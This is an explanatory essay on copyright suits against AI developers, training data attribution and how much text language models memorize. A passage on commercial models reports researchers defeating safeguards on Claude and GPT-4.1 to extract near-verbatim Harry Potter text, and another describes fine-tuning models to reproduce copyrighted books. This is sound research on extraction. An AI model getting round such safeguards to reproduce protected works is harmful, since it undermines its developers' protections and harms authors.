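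In October 2025, Judge Stein refused to dismiss the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI's outputs infringed their copyrights, mainly because of two outputs about George R. R. Martin's novels: a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs had not attached these outputs to their complaint, but the judge considered them because he treated them as integral to it. He asked how a "more discerning observer" would see them. New York courts use this version of the ordinary-observer test for works that mix protected and unprotected material, and the observer looks for similarity in the protected parts.

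Judge Stein thought such an observer could easily find the summary substantially similar to the novel. Publishers Weekly's *Authors' Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward* quotes him as writing that the summary conveyed the novel's tone and feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes". The detailed plot and the characters are a much stronger basis for the finding than the themes, because anyone may write about power and betrayal. The summary retold a chain of incidents in new words, as the cable-car story did, but it also kept the original characters. The sequel outline resembles the new levels for *Duke Nukem 3D*, which the Ninth Circuit treated as sequels to the original game.

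This part of the ruling has little to do with AI. In 1993 the Second Circuit held that a guidebook infringed copyright by retelling episodes of the television series *Twin Peaks* in detail. Judge Stein's reasoning could also apply to a long plot summary that a person posts on a fan website, and that person would then have to rely on fair use. Law360's *US judge denies OpenAI bid to dismiss authors' copyright claims* (2025) noted that he expressed no view on whether fair use protects ChatGPT's summaries.

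The ruling gives the authors much less than the every-output theory would have. It helps Martin with two outputs, but it does not help a novelist whose book was in the dataset if ChatGPT has never repeated the book's plot.

In December 2025 Judge Stein ruled on a similar motion in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). He dismissed two of the publisher Ziff Davis's claims completely and a third in part. According to *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, a post on Barry Sookman's blog, the decision confirms that a claim about infringing outputs can survive a motion to dismiss.

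### The motions for summary judgment

In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted material is fair use, along with related claims. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*), and he had not ruled by mid-November. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

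The parties can now use evidence when they argue about outputs. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told the court in October that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 chats. The figure is OpenAI's own and counts only verbatim outputs. A search for matching wording would miss the summary of *A Game of Thrones* that Judge Stein considered similar enough to infringe.

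The newspapers' examples may overstate how often the model copies, because a plaintiff can keep prompting until copied text appears. Matthew Sag, a law professor, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that courts should judge a model by its outputs under realistic conditions. That approach is sensible for deciding whether training is fair use, which depends on what the model is for, but it doesn't work well for a claim about a particular output, because even a rare copy can infringe.

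Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending suits against AI companies. Most challenge training, but a growing number allege that outputs are too similar to existing works. Lemley used to represent defendants in some of these suits, including Stability AI and Meta. A Munich court has already ruled on the merits of such a claim, holding in November 2025 that ChatGPT infringed copyright by reproducing song lyrics.

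### Outputs that draw on many works at once

The harshest critics of these rulings say that comparing one output with one work misses the main harm. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 romance novels and its customers use it to publish hundreds of new ones a week. Together the new novels take a large share of the market, and every novelist in the dataset loses sales. But none of these novelists can point to an infringing output, because no new novel is substantially similar to any of the 20,000.

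One reply is that copyright is supposed to work this way. The new novels share with the old ones a genre, its usual situations and a manner of telling them. The 20,000 novelists took the same things from earlier writers without paying. The Congressional Research Service, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2025), says that copyright generally protects specific works and not an artist's overall style. If every romance novelist had a claim on every new romance, romance novelists would collectively own the genre.

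The reply is weaker when an output takes a little expression from many works, such as one sentence from each of fifty novels. Each novelist's loss may be too small for a claim, though a novelist whose sentence is distinctive and important to her book may still have one. The remaining gap in protection is small, and it also exists when human writers do the copying.

The judges, then, seem to have drawn the line for outputs in the right place. The critics have a stronger argument about training. The company in the example copied 20,000 novels in full, which an ordinary romance writer does not do, and a claim over those copies does not depend on what any output looks like. Meta and OpenAI did not ask the judges to dismiss that claim in *Kadrey* and *Tremblay*.

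Harm to the whole market can matter in a fair use analysis, because one factor is the effect on the market for the original. The Copyright Office has suggested that outputs in an author's style could count against fair use by causing "market dilution". Sag replies that this harm is speculative and collective, and that individual owners' rights are a poor tool for addressing it, but he accepts that less direct substitution might count in some cases.

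In 2023 Judge Chhabria rejected the theory that every output of a model is a derivative work of its training data, but he has been more receptive to arguments about the market. In 2025 he held that Meta's training was fair use but, as Lemley and Cooper note, emphasised that the authors had presented too little evidence about the effect on the market for their books. Better evidence could change the result in another case. Authors would then win compensation for the copying of their books, but new romances generated by the model would still not be derivative works.

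Outputs like the cable-car story are hard to find, and the reply about genre and style does not address this more practical problem. OpenAI's expert could search 20 million chats because the company had the records and was defending a very large lawsuit. A short-story writer cannot get such access without suing first, and to get past a motion to dismiss she needs an output to show the judge.

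## How training gives each example more or less influence

A writer who cannot find an infringing output might instead ask how much her story contributed to the model. Computer scientists call the study of this question training data attribution. They define an example's influence as how much the model's behaviour would change if the example were left out of the training dataset. Almost every example has some influence, but some have far more than others. Henderson and Lemley relied on that inequality when they doubted that an output could be a derivative work of a whole dataset. Recent experiments support them on this point, though the measurements are less precise than a court would want.

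### How one example moves the weights

Developers feed training examples to a model in batches. For each example, the software calculates a loss, which is high if the model gave the actual text a low probability. It also calculates a gradient, a list that records, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased. It then moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction:

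θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) × Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

Here θₜ is all the weights after t steps, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of that loss. The sum (Σ) covers the B examples in the batch, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) analyses this form of training, called stochastic gradient descent. Developers of large models mostly use refinements such as Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight according to earlier gradients.

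A single example makes up a tiny share of training. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained in batches of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. The longest runs covered 500 billion tokens, or about 244 million sequences, in 238,500 steps. "The Return Half", at 4,000 words, would fill about three of those sequences, so its gradients would enter the batch average in at most three steps.

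How much an example changes the model's weights also depends on how well the model already predicts it. If the model gives a sentence a high probability, the gradient is small and the weights hardly change. "Once upon a time" therefore changes a partly trained model very little, while a sentence about a clerk who writes dates in the back of a hymn book would change it more.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, which is its prediction for the price of a ferry ticket. It trains on four tickets, which cost £2, £3, £3 and £12. The loss on a ticket with price y is ½(θ − y)², so the gradient is θ − y. With one ticket per batch and a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves θ halfway towards that ticket's price.

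If the guess starts at 0 and the £12 ticket comes first, the guess rises to 6. The £2 ticket brings it down to 4, and the two £3 tickets bring it to 3.50 and then 3.25. Without the £12 ticket, the guess would have ended at 2.50, so that ticket moved the guess by 6 at first but changed the final result by only 0.75. If the £12 ticket comes last, the guess ends at 7.25, and the ticket changes the final result by 4.75.

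Each later step halved what was left of the first ticket's effect, from 6 to 3, 1.5 and 0.75. In a model with one weight, a step multiplies the surviving effect of an earlier example by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss on the new batch. Curvature is how fast the loss's slope changes as the weight changes. In the ticket model, η is 0.5 and h is 1, so each step halves the effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive the same rule for models with many weights, where h is replaced by a table of curvatures called the Hessian. In their rule, the example's own gradient also adds to the effect each time the example is used again.

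The rule explains why later training erases some changes and preserves others. Where the loss on later batches curves upwards, training on them moves the weights back and the change fades. Where the loss on those batches barely depends on a combination of weights, h is close to zero and a change to that combination survives. In some directions the loss also curves downwards, so 1 − ηh is greater than 1 and the effect of an early example can grow.

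### Leave-one-out influence and its shortcut

The standard definition of influence compares two complete training runs. For an example z in a dataset D,

influence of z = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z))

where θ(D) means the weights after training on D, and m is whatever the researcher wants to measure. For the lighthouse story, m could be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its text. The influence of "The Return Half" on the lighthouse story would then be the drop in that number after retraining without "The Return Half". Researchers call this the leave-one-out effect.

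If the ticket model is trained until its average loss is as low as possible, its guess equals the average price, £5. The table compares this guess with the result of removing each ticket.

| Ticket removed | New guess | True influence | Influence-function estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12 | 2.67 | +2.33 | +1.75 |
| £2 | 6.00 | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| One £3 ticket | 5.67 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| Both £3 tickets | 7.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

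The outlier has the most influence because it is furthest from the guess based on the other tickets. One copy of the £3 ticket has the least, partly because the other copy still lowers the guess when the first is removed. Removing both copies has three times the effect of removing one.

The last column comes from influence functions, which statisticians invented in the 1970s and two computer scientists, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, adapted to neural networks in 2017. They avoid retraining by working from the finished model:

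influence of z ≈ −(1/N) × ∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

N is the number of training examples, and ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, which describes the push that z would still give to the finished weights. H is the Hessian of the average training loss. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts that push into a change in the weights, which is small in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrains them. ∇m(θ) lists how sensitive the measurement is to each weight. The raised T means multiplying these sensitivities by the weight changes entry by entry and adding up the results.

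In the ticket model, N is 4, H is 1 and ∇m is 1. The gradient for the £12 ticket is 5 − 12 = −7, so the estimate is 7/4, or 1.75. This is too low because the formula treats removal as a small change in the ticket's weight and keeps H fixed, although removing one ticket also removes a quarter of the curvature. The error is tiny for a single example among millions, but it can be serious for a large group of examples.

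### What makes one example matter more than another

The strongest evidence is for the effect of repetition. Wei and colleagues gathered book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts, and randomly assigned each to be inserted into the training dataset 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Comparing the inserted texts with those left out shows the average effect of insertion without a separate training run for each text.

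In one model with 8 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training data, inserting a Wikipedia passage into the data four times was enough to make the passage measurably more probable. The model became more likely to continue a passage word for word only after about 16 insertions. On several sets of test questions, a single insertion raised accuracy.

When Wei and colleagues spread the inserted texts through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, each additional copy increased memorization less on nearly every test. A story that appears on four websites therefore has less influence on a model trained on the whole web than on one trained on a small collection of fiction.

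Rarity can raise or lower a text's influence. If nothing else in the training data resembles a text, removing it would also remove whatever the model learned from it. But a model usually needs to be trained on a fact more than once to learn it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 7,731 facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital. The model got 13.4% of them right in all three phrasings of the question. It got 20.5% right among the 3,221 facts whose two names occurred together at least ten times, and about 8% among the rest.

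When a text appears in training matters as much as the ticket example suggests. Wei and colleagues trained six models with a billion weights each and inserted the same texts only during a particular half or quarter of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them. Checkpoints saved during training showed that a model can memorize such texts and then forget them. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the final model retained more of them than a model trained on them throughout the run. The tests detect recall of particular texts, so the early texts may still have had fainter effects on the final model.

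Larger models memorize more from the same exposure. On every test, the model with 8 billion weights memorized more than the one with 1 billion at the same number of copies, and it took fewer copies for any effect to show.

The broader effects of training data change less with model size. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of various sizes on ten different datasets and compared their losses on six tests. The datasets that helped or hurt a model with 57 million weights generally did the same for one with 760 million, which took 175 times as much computing power to train. The results matched less closely on two tests of factual question answering, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Model size therefore seems to matter more for particular facts and wordings than for the general effect of training on, for example, encyclopedias instead of web pages.

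A model's design and training method also affect how much it memorizes. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with 1.1 billion weights each and identical training data. One was trained in the usual way to predict the next token. The other was a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage. After each model had trained once on a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, the researchers gave it the text before each of 3,000 email addresses. They counted an address as memorized if the model had at least an even chance of producing it in 10,000 attempts. The next-token model had memorized 213 addresses and the diffusion model at most 16. The test favours the next-token model, because that model is trained to continue a text from its beginning.

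A model's proportions can also affect how much it memorizes. In *Capacity Matters*, Changalidis and Härmä (2025) trained small models on data from a medical vocabulary and found that the amount they could memorize depended mainly on embedding size, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Adding layers helped little.

Chance also affects how much influence an example has, through the random starting weights and the shuffling of the data. The shuffle determines which other examples are in the same batch, and so help change the weights at that step, and which come later and can overwrite the example's effect. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a model with 300 million weights several times on the same 200 million tokens. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the shuffle changed,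 and 0.0082 when both did, so either source of chance alone produced nearly as much variation as the two together.

The random noise that developers add to training pictures is another source of chance in image generators. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that varying only this noise reproduced 77% of the normal spread in a standard quality score, compared with 67% for varying only the starting weights and 51% for varying only the data order. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the effects overlap.

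Fine-tuning gives a few examples far more influence than they would have in pretraining, the long first stage of training on the full dataset. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied sections that volunteers had added to Wikipedia articles about animal welfare. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, on 118 of these sections and another on 118 ordinary Wikipedia passages. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On the animal welfare text, the copy trained on animal welfare sections had a perplexity of 8.4, compared with 12.4 for the copy trained on ordinary passages and 11.9 for the original model.

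According to a table in *Hubble*, the original model had trained on about nine trillion tokens, yet 118 short texts noticeably changed its predictions. They came last in training, in batches of four rather than a thousand or so. Two of the study's three authors belong to animal advocacy groups with an interest in showing that such editing works. Also, although the abstract calls the test text "held-out", the methods section describes testing each model on the sections it had trained on, so the improvement may partly reflect familiarity with those sections.

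### How influence spreads across a dataset

Attribution studies use the shortcut formula, or a relative of it, to estimate which training texts most influenced a given output. Until recently, most researchers assumed that the formula worked on language models. Sindlinger and colleagues tested that assumption. They removed the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact from the training data and trained a second model on the rest. If only the original model had learned the construction or fact, they could conclude that it had done so from the removed sentences. They then checked whether three versions of the formula ranked those sentences as the most influential.

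On average, the formula scored the missing sentences higher than the rest of the data. The lists of the ten most influential sentences for each output were less accurate. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the right construction. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the best version reached 30%, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100%.

The results for facts are the most interesting for copyright. With the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both names in the fact, such as Paris and France, and another 66% mentioned just one. Some were little more than datelines, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Much of the influence behind a correct answer thus seems to come from texts that never state it.

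Sindlinger and colleagues got a similar result when they retrained without any sentence they could find that contained both names in a fact, and without many that contained only one. Accuracy on facts with at least ten joint mentions fell from 20.5% to 17.3%. The removal helped on some questions. Without the sentences about Warsaw, for example, a model could stop naming Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic and correctly name Prague. A training example can therefore have a negative influence on a correct answer.

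Brazilek and colleagues got a much clearer result on a much smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the volunteers' 118 animal welfare sections together with the 118 ordinary passages, and traced each text's effect through every training step. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential texts were all animal welfare sections in each of five runs, which shuffled the training data differently. For general questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten were animal welfare sections, about as many as expected by chance. The most influential sections contained specific commitments with dates and names, while brief statements of a politician's position had little effect.

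Ruis, Mozes and colleagues ran the largest experiment here, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They sampled five million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, from the pretraining data of two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They then estimated each document's influence on each model's answers to 80 questions. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and half asked for simple mathematics, such as the slope of a line through two points.

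Influence near the top of the rankings followed a power law, falling steeply at first and then ever more gradually. If the exponent were 1, for example, the tenth document would have a tenth of the first one's influence and the thousandth a thousandth. A few documents therefore matter far more than the rest, but very many others have a little influence. Influence would have to drop much more abruptly for outputs to be collages of particular images, as the artists who sued Stability AI described them. Works in the dataset were also far from contributing equally.

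For the smaller model, at least one of the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Ruis and colleagues found full or partial answers to many of the mathematical questions elsewhere in the sample, so missing data doesn't fully explain their absence from the top 500.

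The influential documents for the mathematical questions mostly showed how to do the calculation. For each of the 20 questions about slopes, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included code or mathematics for finding a slope, and a document that influenced one of these questions usually influenced the others. Copyright does not protect a method of calculation, so this kind of influence would not give the writer of a textbook or program a claim to the answer. Factual answers depended on more specific documents, whose influence varied more from question to question.

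The study did not cover fine-tuning data, and its sample may have missed some very influential documents. For the question with the steepest power law, the top-ranked document was unrelated to the question, and the researchers thought this might be noise.

Roger Grosse and colleagues first estimated influence in large language models in 2023, for models with up to about 50 billion weights. In later accounts of their findings, Ruis and colleagues report that larger models drew on data more abstractly related to the output, and Sindlinger and colleagues emphasise that the influence scores depended more on surface features of the text than on its meaning.

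A simpler way to connect an output with the dataset is to search for matching words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that does this while the user waits. It takes an answer from OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public, and finds passages that appear word for word among trillions of training tokens. A search like this would immediately find the copied opening of "The Return Half" but miss the cable-car story. It also doesn't measure influence, since a matching phrase may be a common one that the model learned from thousands of other texts.

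### Why the estimates are unreliable

Retraining would settle most disputes about influence, but it takes too much computing power to be practical. Wei and colleagues used 7,620 GPU-hours (a GPU is a chip used to train AI models) to train one model with 8 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, far less data than commercial models use. Repeating that run five million times, each time leaving out a different one of the documents that Ruis and colleagues sampled, would take about 38 billion GPU-hours, or more than four years on a million GPUs.

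Retraining once without a document is not enough to measure its influence, because two runs on identical data give different models. Part of any change in an output's probability is therefore due to chance. *LoRIF* (2026) accounts for this by repeating each training run with 50 different random seeds. Measuring the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a dataset of 1,024 took 2,550 training runs of a small model, 50 on the full dataset and 50 for each removal.

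Some examples change the range of possible results more than the average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues identified pictures of handwritten digits whose removal barely affected a model's average result but changed how much retrained models varied. There is therefore no single answer to how much such a picture contributed.

The estimates are also noisy. *f-INE* (2025) describes current methods as extremely sensitive to the random seed, starting weights, batch size and shuffling. Researchers therefore often average several estimates, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) explains. Brazilek and colleagues found noise even with 236 texts. The edits dominated every ranking, but individual edits changed rank between runs. A section about a restaurant chain's slow progress on cage eggs was in the top ten in four of the five runs, and several other edits were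 there in three.

Different versions of the formula also give different results. Computing the Hessian for billions of weights is impractical, so every method approximates it. In tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts, while a method that leaves out the Hessian was consistently the worst. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks.

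A stricter check is to predict the behaviour of models retrained on different parts of a dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues did this for image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was about 0.21, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low correlation to both the method and the randomness of retraining. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies of language models have also found that estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effect of removing data or changing its weight.

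*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that its method agrees strongly with retraining models from scratch. When Ruis and colleagues removed the documents their method ranked highest from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained, accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed documents at random. These methods can therefore identify useful groups of documents, but measuring one document's share in one output is much harder.

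Even a perfect measurement of influence would leave the legal question open, because the text that most influenced an output may not share its wording or even its subject. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) describes three OLMo models that were asked to name the person who escaped from Alcatraz. For two of them, the top-ranked document came from pretraining, was highly relevant, and scored above 0.2. For the third, the top example from the later stages of training was irrelevant to the question and scored 0.029.

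Even if "The Return Half" were ranked first among the influences on the lighthouse story by a perfect attribution method, its writer's claim would fail because the two stories lack similarity. The same finding about the cable-car story could help her prove copying in fact. Some people have proposed using attribution more broadly, to decide infringement or pay creators.

A text can have little influence even on an output that obviously copies it, because the influence of a group isn't the sum of its members' influences. Unrelated texts do seem to act more or less independently. Wei and colleagues found that inserting their book passages, biographies and test questions together gave much the same results as inserting one kind at a time. Texts that have the same effect don't act independently, as with the two £3 tickets in the ticket model. If a thousand websites carry the same poem, a developer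 can delete any one copy and the model will still recite the poem. Each copy therefore has a leave-one-out influence close to zero, even on an output that reproduces the poem line by line.

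## Memorized passages, where one work's influence shows in the output

When a model recites a poem, a judge can compare the output with the poem without needing to measure how much each copy of the poem influenced the model. Computer scientists have spent several years studying how often models can recite their training data and which works they can recite.

### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a passage if training has encoded it in the weights so strongly that the model gives it an unusually high probability. Extracting the passage means getting the model to output it. Lemley and Cooper compare a memorized passage to a loaded die that lands on 3 in 95% of rolls. They stress that "memorization" is a technical term and doesn't mean that models remember as people do.

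A model that produces a long passage word for word must have memorized it, unless the prompt supplied the words. But if nobody manages to extract the story "The Return Half" from a model, the weights may still contain a copy of it, because another prompt or more attempts might have worked.

Nearly all the evidence of memorized passages comes from researchers who were trying to extract them. Lemley and Cooper note that few studies have looked at how often ordinary users receive such passages without trying to. OpenAI's figure of 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats is one of the few available.

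### Measuring a passage by its probability

The usual test takes 100 tokens from a text in the training dataset. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Older studies looked only at the model's single most likely continuation, so the answer was yes or no. But AI products usually choose tokens partly at random, so newer studies calculate how likely the exact continuation is. They multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token:

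P(passage) = P(t₅₁ | t₁, …, t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ | t₁, …, t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ | t₁, …, t₉₉)

Researchers can measure how likely a model is to reproduce a passage without generating any text. They run the real passage through the model once, read off the probability of each token, and multiply those probabilities together. The product shrinks very quickly unless every probability is close to 1.

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of all 50 | Average number of attempts to get the passage |
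|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | about 2 |
| 90% | 0.5% | about 190 |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.00000000000009% | about 1.1 quadrillion |

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as extracted if the model's probability of producing it is at least 0.1%. At that threshold, one person would need about a thousand attempts on average to get the passage, but if a million users sent the model the same opening, about a thousand of them would receive it.

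### Why a short match proves little

Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before inferring memorization. Cooper (2026) explains why in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, using the phrase "two cups on the table". A model that writes good English could produce those five words without having memorized any particular book. Each extra word multiplies the ways the sentence could have continued, so a long match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

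Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how misleading short matches are. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, and 5,000 from entries written after its training cutoff. The model could not have memorized the newer passages, so any match with them was a false positive.

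When the test required only ten matching tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was 1.84%. Ordinary predictability could therefore account for about 24% of the apparent extractions. With 50 tokens, the model completed only 0.74% of the passages, but the false-positive rate was close to zero, and the one apparent false positive turned out to have been in the training data.

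Comparing text from before and after a model's training also exposes tests that don't prove memorization. A chatbot will repeat a paragraph of a famous novel if a user pastes it in and asks, but it will also repeat a paragraph the user wrote that morning. Cooper and colleagues tried a published extraction test on Llama 2, and it succeeded both with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Meta trained the model.

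### Books in open-weight models

Most early studies reported the average share of a dataset that a model had memorized, so a novelist couldn't use them to learn whether a model had memorized her book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues instead tested 14 models with published weights on 200 individual books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers picked 100 at random. The rest included books by the writers suing Meta and a mixture of popular and obscure titles.

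The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, testing a new 100-token sequence at each step, so *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 overlapping sequences. They then calculated each book's coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage.

Most models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, but the exceptions were extreme, as the coverage figures for two novels show. Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, wrote *Sandman Slim*.

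| Model | Book | Passages with probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
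| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

At the study's threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96% of *Harry Potter*. Coverage adds up separate passages, so it doesn't prove that the model can reproduce the whole book in one piece. However, starting from the book's first few words, the model produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The copy scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting.

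Models of similar size differed widely on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Training choices and repeated text make influence uneven in general, and they probably account for much of the difference here.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized, on average, about 0.6% of randomly chosen sequences from Books3. Such a figure may be accurate when a company quotes it in court, but it doesn't show how much of *Harry Potter* the model memorized. Cooper and colleagues argue that this variation between books makes class actions a poor way to bring claims about memorization, since one author's result doesn't predict another's.

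Low coverage doesn't always mean a model has memorized little. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when the researchers gave it 50 tokens at a time, but nearly 80% when they gave it 800. Even with the extra context, the Llama models reproduced almost nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations from four books published in 2025, which were not in their training data.

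### Near-exact passages and unreachable ones

The copied opening of "The Return Half" has four words changed, so a test that requires an exact match could miss it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, addressed this by adding up the probabilities of continuations that differ from the original by only a few tokens.

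In one example, a Llama model with 13 billion weights had a 14.3% chance of continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with Fitzgerald's exact words. Two slightly different versions had chances of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the chance of an exact or near-exact copy was at least 35.8%. A test that checked only the most likely continuation for an exact match would have missed this, because that continuation differed slightly from the original.

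Nobody can add up the probabilities of every near-exact version, because there are more than a trillion ways to change just two of 50 tokens. The researchers searched for the likeliest versions, so their totals are minimums. For OLMo 2 32B, counting near-exact versions raised the share of Wikipedia passages that met the 0.1% threshold from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages with no chance of coming out exactly had more than an 85% chance of coming out almost exactly. Older experiments therefore probably understated how much text models could reproduce closely enough to infringe.

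Memorized text can also be impractical to extract. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared four books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with newer books by the same authors, published after the training data ended. They first removed quotations from older works, such as the lines of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a recent *Hunger Games* novel. They then used the most predictable 50-token passage in each new book as a baseline, and inferred that the model had memorized any passage in the corresponding older book that was more predictable.

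The baselines ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, or an average probability of roughly 30% to 40% per token. By this standard, the model had memorized 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. It had memorized almost nothing of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ will never appear in practice. A 95% chance of seeing it would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out exactly and 18.7% almost exactly. Cooper and colleagues propose that researchers call text extractable only if it beats the baseline and would appear within a realistic number of attempts.

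For an author suing over outputs, the smaller figures should matter most, though the 68.5% figure may matter more to a claim about the weights.

### Books in commercial models

Companies add safeguards to their commercial models to stop them from reproducing copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. The share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that appeared in the output, counting only long, near-exact stretches, was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter.

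The researchers had to defeat safeguards to get the text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from Gemini and Grok. This difference could matter in court. In the study of open-weight models, Cooper and colleagues suggest that the case against a developer is stronger if simple prompts produce infringing text. If a user (perhaps a plaintiff's lawyer) has to work hard to get it, the user should probably bear some of the responsibility.

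Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books in copyright, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized, and most of the experiments yielded 10% or less of the text, so *Harry Potter* was not typical. But Claude produced nearly all of two books in copyright and two in the public domain, which shows that commercial models can memorize whole books too. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers chose the settings that extracted the most text from each model and don't claim to have reached the maximum.

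### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, then had them write passages from summaries of 81 copyrighted books. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with single word-for-word runs of more than 460 words. They concluded that the weights store copies of books, and suggested that such outputs could replace the originals. Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia Law School, was a co-author.

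The 85–90% figure depends on a loose definition of coverage. Each model wrote 100 versions of each passage, and Liu and colleagues looked for runs of five or more words that matched any part of the book. They discounted five-word phrases that also appeared in the summary. A word in the book counted as covered if one match in any version included it.

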